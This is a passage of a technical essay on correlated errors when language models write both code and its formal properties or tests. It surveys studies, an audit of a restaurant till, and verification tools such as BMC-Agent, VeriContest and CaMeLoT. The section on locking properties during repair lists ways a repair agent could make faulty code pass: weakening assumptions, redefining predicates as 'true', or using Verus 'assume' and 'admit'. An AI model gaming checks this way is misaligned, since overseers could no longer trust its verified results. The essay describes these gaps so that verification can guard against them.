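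One geometric mistake caused most of the overlap. Two of the conditions ask whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The correct test uses the smallest circle that contains the points, but many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger. Changing the programming language or the tool often made no difference. When both programs in a pair had failures, they failed on exactly the same inputs in 87 of 158 pairs from different coding tools and 34 of 52 pairs from the same tool.

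Majority voting among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and 68% of the possible trios never failed. Ron and colleagues consider this strong evidence that the method is useful. But voting removed only the unusual errors and left the common one. More than half of all individual failures came from the one very poor program, which any two better ones can outvote. The trios that failed did so on about 416 inputs on average, and never on more than 419, which is close to what the shared mistake about circles would produce.

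The experiment uses only one task, which researchers have discussed for 40 years, so the language models may have seen related material in training. That could have made their programs better or more alike. Each combination produced only one program, so the results don't show how much a model varies between attempts.

A larger study suggests that the pattern is general. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models and five programming languages on 224 contest-style problems. They compared the gain from majority voting with the gain that would have been possible if the programs' failures were unrelated. Voting achieved 43% of that possible gain with three programs and 44% with five, but less than 30% when all the programs came from the same model. Average reliability rose from 0.88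 to 0.91 with five programs. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the prompt.

### Shared wrong answers outside programming

Voting studies count two programs as failing together even if their wrong outputs differ. Multiple-choice questions show more directly whether language models choose the same wrong answer. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used answers from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models agreed when both were wrong. On Helm, which had 71 models and three wrong options per question, two such models agreed 60% of the time, while random choice among the wrong options would give 33%. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

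Models from the same company agreed more often, but more accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even across different companies and architectures. Better models may therefore make fewer errors, but ones that are harder for another model to catch.

Kim and colleagues also used some models to judge the answers of others. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because a judge that shares a wrong answer marks it as correct. A property written by a second language model can fail in the same way. But a formal property can be wrong in many more ways than an answer to a question with three wrong options, so two models might make the same error less often on properties than these figures suggest.

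In another study, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but a vote could not identify which one. A disagreement between code and properties at least alerts someone to a problem, so comparing them can be useful when a vote would be wrong.

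Estimation questions, such as how many objects of some kind exist, let researchers separate a model's random variation from its lasting errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.906 between the errors of two answers from the same model, and 0.591 between those of two different models. (A correlation of 1 means that the errors rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means no linear relation.) Once each model's average error on the question was subtracted, the remaining variation between its answers was almost uncorrelated. This is close to the situation Eckhardt and Lee described, in which separate attempts vary independently around an error specific to the question. Averaging more attempts reduces the variation but not that error.

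*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and cites values of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Some of the correlation between the models comes from the events, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecast wrong in the same direction. Requirements have no such element of chance, so the results on programs and factual questions are more relevant here.

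### Same session or fresh session

The most direct evidence on separating the work within one model comes from *On the risk of coding before testing*, by Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, which covers unit tests rather than formal properties. Five language models wrote Python solutions to tasks from three benchmarks. For each task, the researchers chose the solution that gave wrong results but failed the fewest of the benchmark's tests, as long as it passed at least half.

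In the first workflow, the researchers asked for tests in a conversation that already contained the faulty program as the model's own answer. In the second, they asked in a fresh session that contained only the task description. They counted a fault as detected if a test failed on the faulty program and passed on the correct one. The first workflow detected about 14% of the faults and the second 25%.

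The researchers also tried fresh sessions that contained both the task and the faulty code. The table shows how many percentage points each arrangement lost compared with a fresh session that contained only the task:

| Model | Fresh session with the code | Same session as the code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.1 | 10.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 15.2 | 13.8 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 18.2 | 17.7 |
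| GPT-5-mini | 12.9 | 13.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.7 | 7.9 |

The two columns are similar, so most of the harm seems to come from seeing the code, whether or not the model appears to have written it. Pasting the code into a new session would therefore help little. Asking the model to reason step by step or to check its own tests did not restore the lost detections either. Vaguer task descriptions without the code worked better than even the original description with it.

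The tests written without the code detected the faulty behaviour more often than the other tests, even though in many cases they reached it less frequently. Konstantinou and colleagues infer that the quality of the expected results probably explains the difference, although they did not measure that quality separately.

A fresh session still missed three quarters of the faults. Some of those misses may come from a shared misreading of the task, and others from tests that never reached the fault. The researchers had deliberately chosen faults that are hard to trigger. The comparison isolates the effect of seeing the code and does not measure how much a different model or a human author would add.

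None of these experiments isolates the effect of authorship on temporal properties. Ron and Nogueira compared programs with other programs, Konstantinou studied unit tests, and the contracts that Wang and colleagues studied came from models that could see the wrong code. A direct experiment would take faulty designs written by one model and collect temporal properties from the same session, a fresh session, a different model and human engineers. It would then count how many faults each set of properties missed, and how many of those misses occurred because a property specified the faulty behavior rather than because it was too weak to detect the fault. Until someone runs this experiment, the size of the benefit for temporal properties can only be extrapolated.

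### Independence in safety standards

Safety standards define independence by who does the work, not by a probability. Under DO-178C, the main guidance for software in civil aircraft, verification is independent when someone other than the developer of an item checks it, or when a tool does an equivalent job. IEC 61508, a general standard for functional safety, calls for a different person, department or organisation to assess a system, depending on the risk.

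These rules address several problems besides shared misunderstandings. A separate reviewer has less reason to defend the design and feels less pressure from the developer's deadlines. But neither definition requires evidence that the two people make unrelated mistakes, and Knight and Leveson's programmers made related mistakes even though they worked at universities about 3,000 miles apart. Language models can also easily satisfy a rule written for people in form only. Two agents with different names and instructions may look like a developer and a verifier even though the same model produces the work of both.

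Aviation also shows why it is risky to calculate reliability as if errors were unrelated. According to Knight and Leveson, the US Federal Aviation Administration requires failures of critical aircraft systems to be "extremely improbable", which in practice means no more than one in a billion hours of operation. Two programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours would seem to meet roughly this target if their failures were unrelated, but they would miss it if even a small share of their failures coincided. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independent failure at such low rates, and that subjective arguments for it are too weak to replace them.

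Engineers can still use two programs without basing the whole safety case on that assumption. Knight and Leveson describe the slat and flap control of the Airbus A310, in which two programs ran on different microprocessors. If their outputs differed by more than a set amount, the system disconnected after a short delay, and backup procedures allowed the aircraft to continue and land safely. Here, as in formal verification, the comparison detects an error only if it makes the two sides disagree.

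### A test environment with the code's misreading

In Dubray's audit of the restaurant till, the payment code and the emulator of the payment company's server contained the same misreading. Both came from the same code repository and, in Dubray's words, the same "author-and-model lineage".

The error concerned repeated payment requests. Each request carries a key so the server can recognise a duplicate and avoid charging the customer twice. When the server receives a key it has seen before, it returns an error message that identifies the existing payment. The till's code looked for the payment's identifier in a particular field of that message, and the emulator put it there. The message from the payment company's own test server did not have that field and gave the identifier only in a link and in a sentence meant for human readers.

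Dubray fed the real server's response into the production code, which raised a general error instead of starting the recovery procedure for repeated requests. The audit could not have found this, because every recorded run it used came from the emulator. A reference version of the formal model reproduced all 101 recorded steps, but this showed only that the model matched the code's behavior with the emulator.

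The misreading also made one of the audit's findings wrong. The model checker had found a run in which the till declines a payment although the customer can still be charged, and leaves no record for recovering the charge. That run goes through the same recovery procedure, so it can't happen with the real server. There, the till leaves the payment for a later check, which is slower but doesn't lose it. A shared error can therefore cause false alarms as well as hide bugs.

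Dubray calls this a "correlated oracle", where an oracle is whatever determines which results count as correct. The test that exposed the error was limited to the payment company's test system and one version of the interface, without a physical card terminal. But for this error, one response from an outside source was more useful than any number of further proofs based on the emulator.

The code, the emulator and the formal model also lacked a rule about who could issue refunds. A draft of the fix for the audit's findings issued refunds automatically, until Dubray, who owns the restaurant, objected. The till had no refund permissions for individual employees, so automatic refunds would in effect have let anyone on the staff issue them. Dubray moved refunds to the payment company's website, where a separate login controls who can make them. A model checker could have verified the draft against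 every property in the audit and still missed the problem, because the rule depended on how Dubray wanted to run the business, which only he knew.

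## Independent sources for the properties

By taking properties from sources other than the code's author, a team can rely less on an owner happening to notice a mistake, as Dubray did with the refunds. It can use general rules, a separate author who never sees the code, example outputs, review by someone who knows the requirement, or structured statements that trusted software turns into formulas. These are all meant to lower the chance that the properties accept a wrong program, but each can still share some errors with the code.

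### Rules fixed before the program exists

Some properties apply to almost any program, such as never reading outside an array, overflowing a number or deadlocking. These properties come from the programming language or the type of system, so a misreading of the requirement can't distort them, and nobody has to rewrite them for each program.

BMC-Agent, which Sun and colleagues built to check C and Rust code, finds many of its bugs with such rules. It works as follows:

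1. Language models propose a contract for each function and decide which optional checks to switch on, such as those for integer overflow or invalid pointer arithmetic.
2. A bounded model checker examines each function separately, with stubs in place of some of the functions it calls.
3. If the checker finds a counterexample, BMC-Agent puts the real functions back and looks for callers that could supply the failing inputs.
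4. A language model writes a small program that should trigger the failure, and BMC-Agent runs it.
5. A final audit sets aside failures that could not occur in the deployed system, for instance because they need an impossible hardware state.

Sun and colleagues used the results to propose 42 fixes for Linux, and the maintainers have merged 14. Most of the 14 concern drivers that handle errors badly, for example by switching off a clock after failing to suspend the device. The team also confirmed 68 defects in 11 other projects by reading the source code, including seven in the C compiler that Anthropic produced with Claude Code. The merged fixes are stronger evidence because the Linux maintainers judged them independently.

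A comparison with FM-Agent shows what these rules miss. Both tools examined VibeOS, a small operating system written with a lot of help from AI. FM-Agent, whose specifications draw on more than the code, reported 120 candidates, of which Sun and colleagues confirmed 20 as bugs. BMC-Agent reported 43, of which they confirmed 21:

| Kind of bug | FM-Agent | BMC-Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Number out of range | 11 | 13 |
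| Access outside an object in memory | 2 | 7 |
| Broken contract or wrong order of operations | 6 | 0 |
| Unchecked length in a network packet | 1 | 1 |

One of the six bugs in the third row was in the sound driver, where a function returned 0, meaning success, after part of the playback had failed. Returning 0 doesn't break any rule of C, so a tool can find this bug only if it has a description of what the return value should mean.

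Sun and colleagues estimate that the method costs about 15 US cents and takes about 85 seconds per function on VibeOS. It is only partly independent of the code, because the overflow and memory rules don't come from the code but the contracts do. Sun and colleagues warn that a contract inferred from a function's body alone can specify an error as intended behaviour, so BMC-Agent gives priority to how callers use the function. This helps less when the same language model wrote both the function and its callers.

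### An author who cannot see the code

General rules can't describe what a particular program is for, so a person or a language model has to write properties from the requirement. Hiding the code prevents whoever writes them from copying its mistakes. In the unit-test study by Konstantinou and colleagues, tests written this way detected considerably more faults.

Hiding the code also makes proofs harder. In Wang and colleagues' experiment with C contracts, it cut the share of verified programs by roughly half or more. A team can avoid part of this loss by dividing the work between two authors. One writes the postcondition, which states what the user wants, without seeing the code. The other adds loop invariants and similar annotations, which have to follow the code and help the verifier prove that it meets the postcondition, but may not change the postcondition. The verifier checks the invariants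 too, so a wrong one may block the proof but can't get faulty code accepted.

*VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that includes this second job. It has 1,006 programming-contest problems with solutions in Rust, which the verifier Verus checks against preconditions and postconditions. In the proof task, a language model receives the specification and the code and, without changing either, must add annotations until Verus accepts the result (*Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, 2026). GPT-5.5 succeeded on 13.95% of the problems, although it could write correct code from the description for 92.18%. Newer models may do better. With a success rate like GPT-5.5's, a team that separated the two jobs would have to leave most of its correct programs unproven or pay experts to finish the proofs.

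An author who works from the text alone must also fill its gaps, and may invent requirements by doing so. The arbiter's requirement doesn't limit how long a client waits, but an author might write G(r1 → X g1), "client 1 has a grant one step after each request". An arbiter that serves clients in turn would fail that property.

A small pilot from 2026 measured this risk for executable checks rather than formal properties. A language model wrote the checks from a requirement and the program's public interface, without seeing the code. In one case, 75% of the checks from the standard set-up were valid, and they covered two useful kinds of behaviour. With the set-up that most encouraged exploration, only 30% of the checks were valid, but these covered nine kinds, including five that no other set-up reached. The pilot included only two families of bugs, so its figures are preliminary. They suggest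 that after a broad search for requirements, someone needs to remove the invented ones, or a repair agent might change correct code to satisfy them.

Hiding the code doesn't help if both authors misread the same ambiguous sentence, such as "Client 0 has priority".

### Examples that a property must accept or reject

Example outputs can test a postcondition without any reference to the code. The postcondition should accept every right output and reject every wrong one.

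Such tests also give clearer results than a full proof. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* points out that when a proof fails, the specification may be wrong or the proof may just be too difficult. A statement about particular numbers is easier to settle. The paper's framework, Coins, inserts a test case's input and output into a specification written for Rocq, a proof assistant, and searches for a proof of the resulting statement. To pass, a specification must be valid Rocq, accept the right outputs, reject the wrong ones and be provably equivalent to a human-written one. Some ambiguity remains, because Coins counts an output as accepted only if it finds a proof that Rocq can check. If it finds no proof for a wrong output, the specification may have rejected that output, or the proof may have been too hard to find.

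Xie and colleagues avoid proofs at this stage. Their tool, Post2Exe, translates a Verus postcondition into an ordinary program and runs it on examples, which they produce in three steps:

1. A language model writes a program that generates inputs, and Verus proves that these inputs satisfy the precondition.
2. A solution that the contest website has accepted computes the right outputs.
3. To get wrong outputs, a language model writes five flawed versions of the solution and a mutation tool makes more. If there are still too few, the pipeline alters right outputs directly.

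Half of the problems have more than 2,600 wrong outputs. Post2Exe could translate 85% of the postconditions, and people reviewed the rest by hand. It found that 60 of the translated postconditions, about 7%, accepted a wrong output, even though human experts had already reviewed those 60 for completeness.

One of the 60 belonged to a function that returns the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, or [−1, −1] if the number is absent. The postcondition specified what −1 must mean but didn't forbid other negative numbers, so it accepted [−9, −8]. Xie and colleagues fixed it by requiring each position to be −1 or at least 0.

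The examples in VeriContest are independent because the contest websites have their own hidden tests, which the solution had to pass. If a team used unchecked AI-written code to compute the expected outputs, any mistake in the code would become part of the standard. The method also works best when each input has only one right output. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* mentions 61 additional problems that have no test suites and would each need a special judge to decide which outputs are right. An arbiter is similar, since many different schedules are fair.

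In property-based testing, a person or a program states a claim, and a library generates random values in search of one that refutes it. For instance, one could check whether a postcondition is too weak by claiming that it accepts only the expected output. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Property-Based Testing for Validating Formal Specifications*, a May 2026 post on Ilya Sergey's blog Proofs and Intuitions, reports that this technique detected overly weak specifications in 10% of cases in leading benchmarks for verified code generation.

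Feng and colleagues use the technique in LeetProof, which turns a task description into a verified program in Lean. A language model drafts a specification together with about ten test cases. Lean checks the draft's types, another language-model call reviews it for common mistakes, and Lean's Plausible library then tests it with random values. The team also tried to prove that the specification passed each test, but even simple proofs took too many resources. *VERINA* (2025), a benchmark that also uses Lean, first tries to prove that a generated specification matches the reference and turns to testing if the attempt is inconclusive. The paper reports that the tests were highly accurate even in those cases.

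Random tests take little effort, but they miss many errors. On the CLEVER benchmark, Feng and colleagues' tests flagged less than a quarter as many problems as the later audit by Sosso and colleagues, although the audit covered a wider range of faults. Vempaty and colleagues note that even a large test suite can't expose a mistake about a requirement it doesn't test.

The source of the test cases matters as well. LeetProof takes some from the problem statement, which the code's author did not write, but the language model generates others. If the model has misunderstood the task, its test cases may confirm the misunderstanding.

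All these studies tested preconditions and postconditions. Testing a temporal property requires example runs instead of outputs, and a run that a liveness property should reject must end in a loop.

### Review by someone who knows the requirement

A person who knows what the program is for can catch a misreading that every language model shares. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Property-Based Testing for Validating Formal Specifications* calls expert review the most reliable way to get a good specification, but notes that reading formal statements takes considerable training. Experts also make mistakes. In *VeriEquivBench*, Zeng, Che and colleagues (2026) cite an analysis that found errors in 10% of the expert-written specifications in a Dafny benchmark. Their own review found errors or ambiguities in another 18%.

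Zeng and colleagues propose a way for users without this training to take part. An AI agent writes a Dafny program and its specification, proves that the two are equivalent, and translates the specification back into ordinary language. The user then confirms that the translation describes what they wanted.

The equivalence proof has two directions. First, every result of the code must satisfy the postcondition, which is ordinary verification. Second, every result the postcondition allows must be the one the code returns. In one example, a function returns the larger of two numbers, a and b, but its postcondition requires only that the result be at least a. The code satisfies this, but for a = 3 and b = 5 the postcondition also allows 4, so the second direction fails.

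The check therefore detects weak postconditions, but it gives no evidence that the program is what the user wanted. An author can always get an equivalent specification by restating the code. For example, the properties G(X g0 ↔ r0) and G(X g1 ↔ (r1 ∧ ¬r0)), together with the condition that both grants start at 0, describe the starving arbiter completely. If the code is wrong, any specification equivalent to it is wrong too, because it allows the same results.

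The proof makes the user's review more useful. Because the specification fully determines the code's behavior, an accurate translation of it describes everything the code does, and a user who reads the translation carefully has a chance to spot any mistake.

Requiring equivalence can also exclude good specifications. Zeng and colleagues illustrate their agent with a binary search, whose specification lets the code return any position where the number occurs. If the number can occur twice, the specification allows two results but the code returns only one of them, so the second direction of the equivalence would fail. Similarly, a specification that allows every fair arbiter isn't equivalent to any particular arbiter.

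The experiments don't show how well people do the final review, because Claude 4 stood in for the user. They also give little idea of how often an agent would reach that review today, because current models are considerably stronger than those tested. The best model tested, Claude 4 Sonnet, solved 75.81% of an older set of simple problems but none of the new ones, even with four attempts at each.

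Translating a specification back into ordinary language can introduce errors too. A language model might translate G((r1 ∧ ¬r0) → F g1) as "client 1 eventually gets a grant after asking", leaving out the condition that client 0 isn't asking. Using different models for the translation and the comparison may reduce this risk. To check the specifications in their benchmark, Zeng and colleagues had Grok 4 rewrite each problem description to match the specification and Claude 4 compare the result with the original.

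Reviewers can also look at runs instead of formulas. Anyone who knows the requirement can answer "May client 1 ask forever and never get a grant?" without knowing temporal logic.

### Typed statements compiled by trusted code

Another way to limit mistakes is to prevent the language model from writing temporal logic at all. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) does this for plans written by AI agents. Each plan is a short Python program that calls tools, for instance to send a message or change a password. CaMeLoT translates the plan into a finite model, which the model checker nuXmv checks before the agent calls any tool.

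Some of the properties are security rules fixed in advance. Others come from the user's request, and for these the language model chooses from ten forms and fills in the names of the tools. Trusted code rejects unknown names and badly formed statements, then translates the rest into CTL, where A again means "on every path" and E means "on at least one path". Four of the forms are:

| Form | Meaning | Formula |
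|---|---|---|
| Precedence | b may happen only after a | AG(b → a has happened) |
| Response | b must eventually follow a | AG(a → AF b) |
| Enabled reachability | b must remain possible after a | AG(a → EF b) |
| Absence after | b must never follow a | AG(a → AG ¬b) |

Nikolaou and colleagues tried this on 97 tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark for AI agents, using Claude Haiku 4.5. Every statement was well formed and used valid names. The required actions exactly matched the known solution for 85 tasks, and the team accepted three more in which the actions were correctly conditional. For the remaining nine, the system produced valid formulas with the wrong content, which checking names and form could not detect.

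The team also asked four language models to write CTL directly. The formulas were all valid for 12 of the 97 tasks with GPT-4.1 nano and for 96 with Claude Haiku 4.5. The typed forms therefore prevent few invalid formulas when the model is capable. They probably help reviewers more, since learning ten forms is easier than learning to read arbitrary temporal logic.

Choosing the wrong form can make a property too weak. In one task, the user asks the agent to check recent transactions and then, if something looks suspicious, change the password. The system used enabled reachability, so the formula requires only that changing the password remain possible after the check. A plan that always changes the password satisfies the formula. A plan that changes the password only when nothing looks suspicious also satisfies it, because CaMeLoT's model leaves out the conditions of "if" statements and allows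 either branch to run.

In a smaller test with 20 hand-picked cases, the extracted formulas blocked every faulty plan, passed every correct one and agreed with the formulas people had written. People had also written the plans, so this test doesn't show how often a language model makes the same mistake in a plan and in its properties. That could happen if one model writes both from the same request. The fixed security rules avoid this problem but cover less. In a separate experiment using only those rules, 22 of the 97 plans were allowed to run but failed to do what the user had asked.

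### Locking the properties during repair

An independent property loses its value if a repair agent can rewrite it after a failed proof. CaMeLoT uses counterexamples only to repair the plan. It describes the violation to the language model, asks for a new plan and checks that plan against the same properties. VeriContest's proof task is stricter because the code must also stay the same.

The lock has to cover everything that affects the meaning of a proof. If an agent can't change G(r1 → F g1) but can add the assumption G ¬(r0 ∧ r1), the starving arbiter will pass. Definitions need protection too, since a postcondition that names a predicate becomes empty if the predicate is redefined as "true". Verifiers also have commands that skip parts of a proof. In Verus, "assume" and "admit" make the verifier accept a statement without proof, and two other constructs make it trust a function without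 checking its body. Xie and colleagues built their benchmark using a Verus option that forbids all four.

Properties and assumptions can be wrong, so a team also needs a way to review and change them. BMC-Agent automates part of this review for the conditions it adds to contracts. Sun and colleagues point out that after someone tightens a precondition, the disappearance of a counterexample "carries no information on its own". Callers may already meet the new condition, or it may hide a real failure. BMC-Agent's check against the observed callers is meant to distinguish these cases. On VibeOS, the check rejected 95 proposed changes over 611 rounds of refinement.

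This review is possible because the calling code provides evidence about preconditions. The code contains no such evidence about what the arbiter ought to do, so someone who knows the requirement must decide whether to change that property. A tool can make the decision easier by finding a run that the new property allows and the old one forbids. If an agent proposes to replace G(r1 → F g1) with G((r1 ∧ ¬r0) → F g1), the tool could show a run in which both clients request access forever and client 1 never gets a grant. The reviewer then has to decide only whether that run is acceptable. The agent should also have to justify the change from the requirement, because the code's behaviour could justify any property that the code satisfies.

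### Which sources expose the starving arbiter

The table shows what a model checker would report if the starving arbiter's properties came from each of these sources:

| Source | Property | Result | Starvation exposed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| General rule | The arbiter never deadlocks | passes | no |
| Requirement, read correctly | G(r1 → F g1) | fails | yes |
| Requirement, with "Client 0 has priority" misread | G(r0 → X g0) | passes | no |
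| Code restated and proved equivalent | G(X g0 ↔ r0) ∧ G(X g1 ↔ (r1 ∧ ¬r0)) | passes | only if the user objects |
| Typed statement, response | AG(r1 → AF g1) | fails | yes |
| Typed statement, enabled reachability | AG(r1 → EF g1) | passes | no |

The two typed statements differ by one letter. The weaker one passes because client 0 could always stop making requests, so a grant for client 1 remains possible even in a run where client 1 never receives one.

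General rules would work better if the team had a checklist for arbiters as well as one for programs in general. Freedom from starvation is a standard demand on arbiters, so the arbiter checklist would probably include G(r1 → F g1), and the team would not have to derive it from this requirement. They would still need to recognise the component as an arbiter.

Example runs expose the problem indirectly, by showing that the properties are wrong. The earlier set of three properties derived from the code includes G(r0 → X g0). If both clients ask at every step, these properties accept the run in which client 0 has every grant from step 1 onward and reject the run in which the clients take turns. Someone who knows the requirement would label the first run incorrect and the second correct. But if the team recorded its examples from the existing arbiter, it would label the run that starves client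 1 as correct.

Suppose the team adopts G(r1 → F g1), locks it and asks an agent to repair the code. The agent might propose the arbiter that takes turns, but the model checker would reject this too, because a one-step request from client 1 can still get lost. The agent could add a memory for pending requests, or it could ask the team to approve the assumption that client 1 keeps asking until it has a grant. It could also keep the original arbiter and propose the assumption that forbids simultaneous requests. The model checker can work with either assumption, so the team has to ask the people who build the clients which one is true.
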